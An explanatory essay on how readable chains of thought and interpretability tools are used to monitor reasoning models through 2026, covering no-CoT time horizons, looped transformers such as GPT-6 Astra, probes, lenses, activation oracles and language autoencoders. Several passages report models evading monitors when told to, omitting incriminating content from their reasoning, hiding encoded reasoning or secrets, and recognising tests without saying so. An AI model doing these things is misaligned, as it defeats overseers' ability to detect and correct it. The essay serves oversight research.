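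Barez and colleagues require an explanation to be logically sound, causally relevant and complete, which is much more than a developer needs when checking for cheating. A later version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) concedes that the written steps can be a necessary part of the computation on challenging tasks, and recommends assessing faithfulness task by task.

AI companies were more optimistic about chains of thought. In January 2026, *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described monitorability as a chance to "move beyond treating advanced AI as an impenetrable 'black box'", but warned that technical and commercial pressures could end that chance. OpenAI called monitorability an important layer of its safety strategy and said it aimed to avoid strong training pressure on chains of thought. It also promised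 to report monitorability results for future reasoning models.

Korbak and colleagues called reading the chain of thought an additional layer of safety and did not claim it could replace internal analysis altogether. But they favoured the text in the short term. They wrote that turning mechanistic interpretability into a reliable tool for overseeing models "will require further research breakthroughs", while people could already read chains of thought. In a talk that November, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) called it lucky that models use natural language.

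Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper, works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued for "a portfolio of different things" that each add some confidence that a system is safe, including simple classifiers that read activations. Researchers later compared such classifiers with models that read the text.

Internal analysis can also fail where the text, or even the answer alone, is enough. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave models factual questions with a hint from a supposed authority. In a small set of cases, a language model that read the output identified which answers had changed because of the hint. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Seven analyses of the activations found no compact mechanism behind the change. The mechanism may be spread over too much of the network for those methods to isolate.

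Both sides proposed using internal analysis to check the chain of thought. Barez and colleagues recommended changing activations to see whether the stated steps matter. Korbak and colleagues suggested testing whether interpretability tools also pick out the words a reader considers important. Such checks can be hard to interpret. For example, Lee and colleagues' maps of reasoning traces did not match the effects of blocking attention.

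## 2026: models that reason without writing it down

The argument that a model must write out its reasoning applies only to tasks that are too long for the model to complete in its activations alone. In 2025, researchers had little idea how long a task a model could complete without writing. They began to measure this in 2026, and by September a new model had reached a length they had expected towards the end of the decade.

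### Measuring unwritten reasoning

The usual measure is the no-CoT time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. The main study, "Think Fast" (2026), used over 30,000 questions from tests including school exams, competition mathematics, chess problems and sudoku.

Each question comes with an estimate of how long a person would need. The model has to answer at once, and on most of the tests the answer is a single token, so the model has one forward pass to find it. A few tests ask for something longer, such as a program, but still allow no reasoning beforehand. The researchers correct the scores for lucky guesses, give every test the same weight and fit a curve:

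p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and a sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half.

"Think Fast" found that the horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019, and put GPT-5.5 at about 3 minutes. That figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 50 seconds to about an hour. A model may also recall something that a person would have to work out, so the figure doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 goes through three minutes' worth of human steps in one pass.

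### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same group soon ran it on 37 of their tests and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. They told the model to give its answer as the first token and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens.

Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the tests, which left too few hard questions to fit the curve properly. On the tests with short answers, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no upper bound. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the tests that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes instead. Overall, they judged that the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

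A commenter objected that the imaginary tests had no basis in the data. The researchers replied that Astra still fails many puzzles that take people only a few minutes, so they would be surprised if it could do a day's work in one pass. Their reply is reasonable, but it means an assumption determines much of the result.

The estimates for short tasks change less when the imaginary tests are removed. Astra's success rate falls to 80 per cent at about 1.5 minutes with those tests and at 1 minute without them. With them, h is 18.7 minutes and a is 0.554, so the formula gives Astra an 84 per cent chance of success on a one-minute task and a 34 per cent chance on a one-hour task. Astra can therefore do some surprisingly long tasks without writing out its reasoning, but it is reliable only on short ones.

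The raw scores, which don't depend on the curve, also show a large jump. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 tests.

| Test, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of look-ups, each depending on the last | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
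| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The look-ups are the clearest evidence against relying on models needing to write out their reasoning, because each step depends on the one before and Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten. Models still need to write out their reasoning for Sudoku and KenKen.

Adding meaningless text, the numbers from 1 to 500, after each competition problem raised Astra's accuracy by a further 12 percentage points. These extra tokens don't carry results from the top of the network back to the bottom, so they can't make a chain of steps longer. They probably let the model work on more things at once.

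The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on mathematics alone and at first estimated a horizon of about 30 minutes. Its December figures were higher, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Without writing out any steps, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models that AISI had tested managed at most about 6 minutes. "Think Fast" reports 15 to 24 minutes on its own competition problems, depending on how the curve is fitted, so the two groups' results roughly agree.

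Both results were ahead of the forecast in "Think Fast". Its median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### Better pretraining means less writing

In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study of what causes such changes. It examined two proxies for monitorability. The first was how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and the second was controllability, meaning how well a model can shape its written reasoning when told to.

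They found that a model does more without writing when its base model, the one that pretraining produces, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

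It makes sense that models with lower perplexity have longer no-CoT time horizons. If a web page states a problem and then gives only the answer, a model can predict the answer well only by remembering it or computing it in one pass, and pretraining rewards both. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for this link and argues that every leading developer should publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has.

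This counts against the hope that inference scaling would make models easier to understand. Long written reasoning made part of the computation readable, but pretraining aims to lower perplexity, and lower perplexity moves some of that computation back into the activations. Perplexity falls with more parameters, but also with more or better data, so the written reasoning can become less informative even if networks stop growing.

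Wang, Low and colleagues also found that some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. The second finding matters for inference scaling because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. In March, OpenAI found that models could barely control their reasoning. By September, its *Safety overview* (2026) was reporting that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

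The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

AISI reached a similar view by testing models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, and at evading monitors when told to try. But they still found it hard to keep something out over tens of thousands of words, so long traces remain somewhat useful to a reader, at least for now.

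OpenAI has also proposed slowing AI development by capping perplexity. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) estimates how fast models would improve under such a cap. Among open reasoning models with the same base perplexity, scores on an index of general ability rose 52 per cent as fast as for the best open models overall, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov doubts that this can be assumed for closed models, but if it does hold for them, about half of progress would continue through later training and longer reasoning. A larger share of the improvement might then depend on written steps, but a larger share would also come from reinforcement learning, which can make those steps easier for the model to control.

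### How looped transformers work

The architectural change that attracted most attention in 2026 was the looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026:

1. The model turns the text into vectors, as usual, and passes them through 22 layers.
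2. It feeds the vectors that come out of layer 22 back into layer 1.
3. They pass through the same 22 layers again, with the same weights.
4. Only then does the model convert the last vector into scores for the next token.

Each token therefore goes through 44 layers of computation, but the model only has to store the weights for 22. It saves little else, since it still does about as much arithmetic as a model with 44 different layers. The vectors also differ between the two passes, so the model has to keep separate attention data for each.

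Looping is a form of inference scaling in which each extra loop produces only another set of activations, not written tokens that a person can read.

Huginn, from 2025, took the idea furthest. It has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers: two at the start, four in the middle that run in a loop, and two at the end. The loop starts from random numbers and receives the output of the first two layers again on every pass, so the input is always available to it. The number of passes varied during training, averaging 32, and the finished model can use up to 64. With 64 passes, each token goes through 2 + 64 × 4 + 2 = 260 layers.

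The extra loops seem to add steps of reasoning but very little knowledge. Raschka notes that Huginn's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, largely levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on school mathematics and programming continued to improve. Raschka also describes a study in which looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its multi-step mathematics.

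| Model | Year | Parameters | Distinct layers | Loops | Layers per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2025 | 3.5 billion | 8, of which 4 loop | up to 64 | up to 260 |
| Ouro | 2025 | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2 | 2026 | 3 billion | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie | 2026 | 20 billion | not given here | 2 | not given here |

Later models use far fewer loops. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer with N times the pretraining computation has usually done better to multiply the parameters by N than to loop N times. The paper's own model, Loopie, loops twice and uses about 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters per token. It clearly beat ordinary transformers trained with the same computation. Nanbeige's developers tried a third pass, but it brought little improvement and made training slower and less stable.

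The limit of two loops may not last. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) presents a way to train mixture-of-experts models with more loops, though it tested only models with about 100 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

### What OpenAI confirmed about Astra

Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model is a looped transformer. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the article compared OpenAI's approach to Huginn's and reported that the company was limiting its use of looping to keep the chain of thought legible.

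OpenAI has not confirmed the loops. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be* guesses that Astra has three or four loops. Nobody outside the company can check, because OpenAI has not published the depth of GPT-4 or Astra.

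OpenAI's *Safety overview* confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and states that it is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the drop in monitorability as substantial, while Raschka calls it a bit of a regression.

It is unclear how much the architecture contributed. Pachocki said that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Raschka doubts this, and suspects that a more capable model writes shorter traces because it makes fewer mistakes. Raschka compares Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model that uses 80 per cent more tokens for similar performance, although few people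 worry that Sol is much harder to interpret.

Comparing token counts alone can't show whether Sol's shorter trace leaves out important reasoning. Luna's extra tokens may be mostly wrong turns, or they may be steps that Sol performs in its activations.

A rough calculation suggests that extra layers could explain the jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra, but not most of the improvement since GPT-4. *How concerned should we be* cites a result from "Think Fast" that, among open models, having 1.3 times as many layers is associated with twice the time horizon. Doubling the layers would then multiply the horizon by about six, which is roughly the increase from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to Astra's 19. But if horizons double every year, GPT-4, which is about three years older than GPT-5.5, would have had a horizon of around 20 seconds. Doubling its layers would have raised that to only about 2 minutes, so most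 of the improvement since GPT-4 must have come from something else, most likely better pretraining. The estimated effect of layers is uncertain because the open models also differed in other ways, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one.

### Could OpenAI turn up the loops?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra's number of loops were adjustable and currently set low. A developer under commercial pressure might run the same model with many more loops, perhaps after a little extra training. Greenblatt also worried that the design would make it natural to train much deeper models in future.

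Others replied that the number of steps between tokens matters more than how a developer arranges them. On this view, a model that runs 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor than one that runs 64 different layers once. *How concerned should we be* agrees, and guesses that the looped model may even be slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same weights restricts what it can compute.

The reply is convincing for a model with a known, fixed number of loops, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's question about what happens when that number changes. Making an ordinary transformer deeper takes extra compute throughout pretraining, whereas a developer can do most of a looped transformer's training with few loops and add more at the end.

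Research on existing models suggests that there is a limit to how much extra loops can help. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues ran four looped models for up to 128 loops and measured how much their activations were still changing. In three of them, including Huginn, the activations quickly approached a fixed point, where another pass through the block returns almost the same vectors, so more loops can't add much. The activations of the fourth model, Ouro, never settled. They also found that unstable models like Ouro stop working properly when they run for more loops than they had in training.

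So an existing model will probably either gain little from many extra loops or become unreliable. It might still be possible to train a model to make good use of them. Blayney and colleagues traced much of Huginn's stability to the way it feeds the question back in on every loop. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compared Huginn's design with Ouro's under controlled conditions, and the full Huginn design did better on all ten benchmarks. Developers may therefore have a performance reason to choose the design that also copes better with extra loops. But nobody has published a test of many loops in a model anywhere near Astra's size.

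### Opaque serial depth

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a measure for comparing such architectures, opaque serial depth, which is the number of computing steps a model can take in sequence before its work must pass through readable text. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass, however many tokens the model writes. For a looped transformer, it is the depth of one loop multiplied by the number of loops.

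One earlier proposal was to say that a model reasons primarily in text unless it can take more than 100,000 steps in sequence without writing. By the count used there, one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 steps, so a model would need

100,000 / 400 = 250

loops of a network that deep to reach the limit. With two to four loops, it would take only 800 to 1,600 steps.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a step. Redwood Research uses a finer unit, an operation that combines just two numbers. Adding up 12,288 numbers then takes 14 steps, because each round of adding in pairs halves how many are left. For a standard transformer, this gives a depth of about

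layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

where length is the number of tokens in the text and the brackets mean rounding up. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a maximum length of 2,048 tokens. Its depth is therefore 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064, about 20 times the other count. On this scale, 13 loops of GPT-3 would pass 100,000. A threshold only makes sense with the unit that its author had in mind.

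Redwood Research reports that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has grown little in recent years. Doubling it through loops would therefore equal years of ordinary growth, so "within a factor of two" is less reassuring than a comparison with hundreds of loops suggests.

Other designs would raise the number far more. The "full-bandwidth" transformer, which Raschka also describes, passes the final vector from one token into the computation for the next. Because the computation doesn't have to pass through text between tokens, its depth grows with every token. A model of GPT-3's size that did this for 20,000 tokens would reach a depth of about 160 million. An ordinary transformer that wrote the same number of tokens would do as many steps in total, but would have to pass through text after every 8,064 steps.

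A developer can calculate the measure before training a model, but it leaves out the effects of training. Two models with the same depth can write very different reasoning, and Redwood Research recommends tracking time horizons and monitorability as well. The formula also gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a misleadingly high depth because of long sequences of trivial operations, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in the definition.

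Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has a more basic objection, based on asking experts whether limiting depth restricts a system much. The experts study circuit complexity, the theory of what networks of simple operations can compute. So far they agree that the limit has to be very low to matter, and that one in the hundreds is a "fake bound". Astra's results fit this view, because if Pachocki's statement is accurate, a model no more than twice as deep as GPT-4 can already do some tasks that take people half an hour.

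### Reading the loops

If more of the reasoning happens in loops, researchers will want to read the activations between passes. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which takes a vector from the middle of the network and applies the final step that normally turns the last vector into scores for the next token. This gives a list of the words the vector most resembles. The logit lens seems well suited to looped models, since each pass might produce a slightly better draft of the answer.

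Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, applied the lens to Huginn and found little evidence of a chain of thought that a person could follow. After the eighth loop, the lens mostly produced digits such as "3", "5" and "2" from the first three of the four looped layers, and words like "weekend", "classrooms" and "fly" from the fourth. A second version of the lens, which also applies Huginn's closing layers, disagreed with the first in a consistent way from layer to layer.

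*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour student project, had more success with the second version. Huginn had to add 732 and 359 and answer with only the number, 1091. After 22 loops, the lens still gave the third digit as 0. After 23, it gave the correct digit, 9, and the probability of 9 rose until the last loop. With only 16 loops, the model would have written the wrong digit. The project doesn't show what made the answer change, and it covers only a few short examples.

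Reading a value with the logit lens also doesn't show that the model uses it, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, read the activations and also changed them. The Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the vector at one layer affects the vector at a later one, averaged over many texts:

J = average of ∂h_later / ∂h_earlier

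Multiplying an earlier vector by J estimates its contribution to the later one, and the researcher can then translate that estimate into words. Wang and Reid applied this method to Ouro, to Huginn with 16 loops, and to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers. They fitted the lenses on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about long reasoning traces.

One prompt was about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. To answer it, a model has to represent Italy, which the prompt never names. The lens could follow this concept across 39 layers in Qwen, but in Ouro it could do so only within one loop and not into the next, even though Italy was present in both loops.

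The likely reason is that Ouro's developers trained it to have a usable prediction at the end of every loop. Each loop therefore finishes by turning its conclusions into something close to an output word, which the next loop converts back into its own internal form. A linear map like J can't capture this conversion. The same training makes the plain logit lens work well at the end of each loop. At the ends of the first three loops, its top word matched the model's up to 92 per cent of the time.

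Huginn had no such training, and its concepts do carry over from loop to loop. But the lens could follow them for only about two loops, or eight layers.

A lens can give the wrong impression depending on where it is aimed. When Wang and Reid first aimed the lens at Ouro's final output, it showed only punctuation in the first three loops, as if nothing were happening there. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop onward. Standard software caused another problem because it records activations by layer and, without warning, keeps only those from the last loop.

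Changing the activations was also harder than in an ordinary model. When Wang and Reid removed or replaced a concept in Ouro, the next loop tended to restore it, so they had to repeat the change in every remaining loop. In Huginn, a change had an effect only if they made it within about two loops of the end.

### Easier or harder than an ordinary model?

A looped model is presumably easier to interpret than an ordinary model of the same depth, because it has fewer parameters, but harder than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, because it does more computation with them. The table compares three designs that all have GPT-3's width and maximum context length.

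| Design | Sets of layer weights | Opaque serial depth | Residual stream vectors over 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, run once | 32 | 2,688 | 640,000 |
| 32 layers, run twice | 32 | 5,376 | 1.28 million |
| 64 different layers | 64 | 5,376 | 1.28 million |

Researchers would have half as many weights to examine in the looped model as in the 64-layer one, but just as many activations, unless the two passes were similar enough for one analysis to cover both.

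There is some evidence that interpretability tools can be reused across loops. Blayney and colleagues found that each loop tends to repeat the stages that an ordinary model goes through once, from mixing information between tokens to refining the prediction. A layer's attention pattern was most like its own pattern in other loops. In Huginn, Wang and Reid found that lenses fitted separately to different loops were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. If feature dictionaries carried over as well as these lenses do, a researcher could train one for each layer and use it in every loop. But a dictionary has to capture much more than a lens, and reuse looks less promising in Ouro because its activations shift.

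Contrary to the guess, having fewer weights clearly didn't make Huginn easier to read than Qwen with Wang and Reid's lens. This is the most direct comparison at similar depth, since Huginn with 16 loops runs 68 layers per token and Qwen runs 64. The lens could follow a concept across 39 layers in Qwen but only about eight in Huginn. The two models differ in much more than looping, though. Qwen has nearly eight times as many parameters, and Huginn's developers trained it specifically to reason in its activations.

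The second half of the guess seems more likely to be right. A looped model produces more activations per token than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, and the same weights have to work on inputs from several different stages. Researchers who change the activations may need to repeat the change in each loop. But looping doesn't seem to add much stored knowledge, so it may not add many of the rare features that make up most of a large dictionary.

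Equal parameter counts may not be the fairest basis for comparison, because the looped model is usually more capable. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites research in which looped models nearly matched ordinary ones of the same total depth on reasoning tasks, with a fraction of the weights. It also describes a looped model with 770 million parameters that performed as well as an ordinary one with 1.3 billion. Kidd imagined a similar trade in early 2025, in which a smaller model used more computation to reach the same ability. Unlike Kidd's smaller model, which did its extra computation in writing, a looped model does it in activations that researchers are only beginning to interpret.

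## 2025 to December 2026: reading internals where the text falls short

In 2025, many safety researchers were turning to the chain of thought, while the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope was losing confidence in sparse autoencoders, its main tool for looking inside a model. By the end of 2026, models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, and researchers had returned to studying internals with different and often simpler tools.

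### A practical test for dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check a dictionary against one. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a practical test instead. They reasoned that if dictionaries find the concepts a model uses, those dictionaries should help with some task that people care about for other reasons.

The team trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from activations in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. It used 4,046 prompts for training and tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with different disguises. Some of these prompts wrapped a harmful request in a role-play meant to get past the model's safeguards. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as synonyms for its key words.

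The baseline was a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies the activation vector x by a learned vector w and adds an offset:

score = w · x + b

A high score means "harmful". The SAE versions did the same with one or a few latents in place of the full vector. Smith and colleagues expected these sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents is less able to learn accidental patterns.

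The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A single latent couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded information needed for the task.

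The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues clean their data. Using them, the team found that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a probe could have learned to detect formatting instead of harmfulness. The team thought they could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

One task is not much evidence, and the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. But other groups got similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers built a stronger baseline, which eliminated the improvement. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variation. An SAE can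 therefore score well on reconstruction, the measure used in most of the scaling studies, and still miss nearly all the features it was meant to find.

### The pragmatic turn

Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs. They kept using SAEs for exploratory work, such as debugging strange behaviour, and the team still released Gemma Scope 2 for others to use. They planned next to compare models before and after training, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret reasoning models.

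In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned this into a general policy. The team had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for problems where it could measure progress now, using tasks that stand in for later safety problems. It also recommended "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought before anything more complicated. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognised that it was being tested, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

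Under this policy, internal tools have to outperform reading the written reasoning. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this is a bad way to choose research, because interpretability takes the extra work of looking inside the model but its results are compared with those of methods that skip that work. In its view, the research that survives is therefore whatever passed the test rather than whatever produced understanding.

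I don't think the critic's conclusion follows for monitoring, where a cheap tool that works is what a developer needs.

The policy has another weakness because the baseline can change. A tool that adds nothing to a readable trace today may be valuable once the model writes down less of its reasoning.

### Probes and lenses on long traces

Linear probes take almost no computation to run. A probe on one layer of R1 needs about 14,000 operations per token, compared with the roughly 74 billion R1 uses to generate the token. Running the probe on a 30,000-token trace takes less than 1 per cent of the computation R1 uses to generate a single token.

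Collecting labelled examples takes the most effort, and the result can't be checked without them. A probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts may have learned to detect a feature that often accompanies harm, so researchers need test examples that have one without the other, like the request for synonyms.

Smith and colleagues got their best results by taking the highest probe score anywhere in the prompt, but this method would raise more false alarms on long traces. Suppose a probe gives a false alarm on one token in 100,000, and errors on different tokens are independent. A prompt of 100 tokens then has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, while a trace of 30,000 tokens has a 26 per cent chance. A developer would have to set a stricter threshold for long reasoning, and so would miss more real cases.

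The logit lens translates an activation into words from the model's vocabulary and needs no labels or training. It calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary, and R1 has about 129,000, so reading one layer adds about 2.5 per cent to the computation for writing the trace. Reading all 61 layers takes one and a half times as much computation as writing the trace. For a trace of 30,000 tokens, it also produces 1.8 million word lists, so another model has to read most of them.

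Researchers usually don't know what the lens should find, which makes its output hard to check. For *Unsupervised Decoding of Encoded Reasoning Using Language Model Interpretability* (December 2025), Fang and Marks trained a 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 model to write its reasoning in ROT-13. This code moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Wait" becomes "Jnvg". Because ROT-13 can be decoded exactly, they could compare the lens's output with the decoded reasoning. The lens recovered much of the English from the activations, most accurately in the middle to late layers, and a language model then turned the recovered words into readable sentences.

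This result is encouraging for simple codes. But the model had learned English before it learned to write in ROT-13, so it's not surprising that its activations still resembled English words. A private code that emerged gradually during reinforcement learning might not translate into English this way.

Researchers can also check a lens by changing the activations it reads. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that Anthropic used its Jacobian lens to identify a sparse "workspace" of concepts that a model can put into words, and found that these concepts carry multi-step reasoning. More automatic processing bypasses the workspace, so a word-based lens may miss it.

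### Text and activations from the same trace

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) compares ways of predicting from a reasoning trace whether the model's final answer will be harmful. A linear probe on the trace's activations did better than strong language models, trained text classifiers and people, all working from the trace's text. The probe could also make useful predictions before the model had finished reasoning.

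Much of the difference came from traces in which the final answer didn't match what the reasoning suggested. Predicting the answer from the stated reasoning gives the wrong result in these cases. Some of the text classifiers had also been trained for the task, so training alone doesn't explain the probe's advantage. The probe predicts the outcome but doesn't explain why the model answered as it did, and detecting a new kind of harm would require new labels.

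### Models that describe activations

Other researchers have trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary sentences. *LatentQA* introduced the task, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do it more generally. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt contains a question and a few placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

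h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This makes the added vector as long as the one already there, so activations from different sources have a similar strength. The oracle then writes its answer. Training used about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions and a task in which the oracle predicts the words before or after an activation. Training took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

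Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets. Some had learned to help a user guess a word such as "moon" without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task with hidden coded instructions, it scored 59 per cent against 52. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's text beat the oracle.

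Secrets make good tests because the answer isn't in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that with ordinary prompts, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding words from the activation and answer from those. If it reports that a user is angry, it may have recovered the angry message and inferred the anger from it, which a text reader could have done with less compute. The paper partly addresses this by using better conversational data and activations from several layers and tokens.

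In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a written explanation and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. They used reinforcement learning to reward the first copy when the second succeeded. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that this lets researchers score an explanation without knowing what the activation encodes.

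Before this training, both copies were trained on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, after which they could explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations. The later training raised that to between 60 and 80 per cent. The two copies could have developed a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

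The explanations contained many false claims about the text despite good reconstruction, and more training didn't reduce them. For example, an explanation might name a particular king when the text was only about the king's dynasty. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were more often true.

Researchers can also edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". Researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the explanation, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The new line ended with the mouse rhyme about half the time. In another case, a rigged tool told Claude that the answer to a sum was 492, and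 Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance. An analysis with SAE features supported this, so dictionaries can be useful for checking explanations even if they make poor detectors.

The table gives estimates of the computation needed to read a 30,000-token trace from a model of R1's size, excluding attention. These assume that the oracle and the autoencoder are as large as R1 and that explanations reach the 500-token limit.

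| Reader | Computation, compared with writing the trace | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 0.00002% | New labelled examples |
| Logit lens, one layer | 2.5% | Change the activation |
| 8-billion-parameter model reading the text | 22% | What the model actually did |
| Activation oracle, one question about all tokens | about 100% | Facts absent from the text |
| Natural language autoencoder, 50 tokens | up to 83% | Reconstruction, repetition, edits |
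| Natural language autoencoder, every token | up to 500 times | Reconstruction, repetition, edits |

The oracle's figure is a best case. One of its training tasks used at most 20 activations at a time, and nobody has shown that it can interpret 30,000.

### What the model did not write

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them as tests, and it may do so without writing it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic also used the autoencoders to compare Claude Opus 4.6's activations with its text on this point. They generated explanations of the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if any explanation mentioned being tested. A separate grader looked for the same thing in the text.

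The explanations indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's text never mentioned it. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both of them about designing evaluations. Nobody can observe what the model believed, but the measure rose and fell as expected when the team steered the model towards or away from thinking it was in a test. It also generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic.

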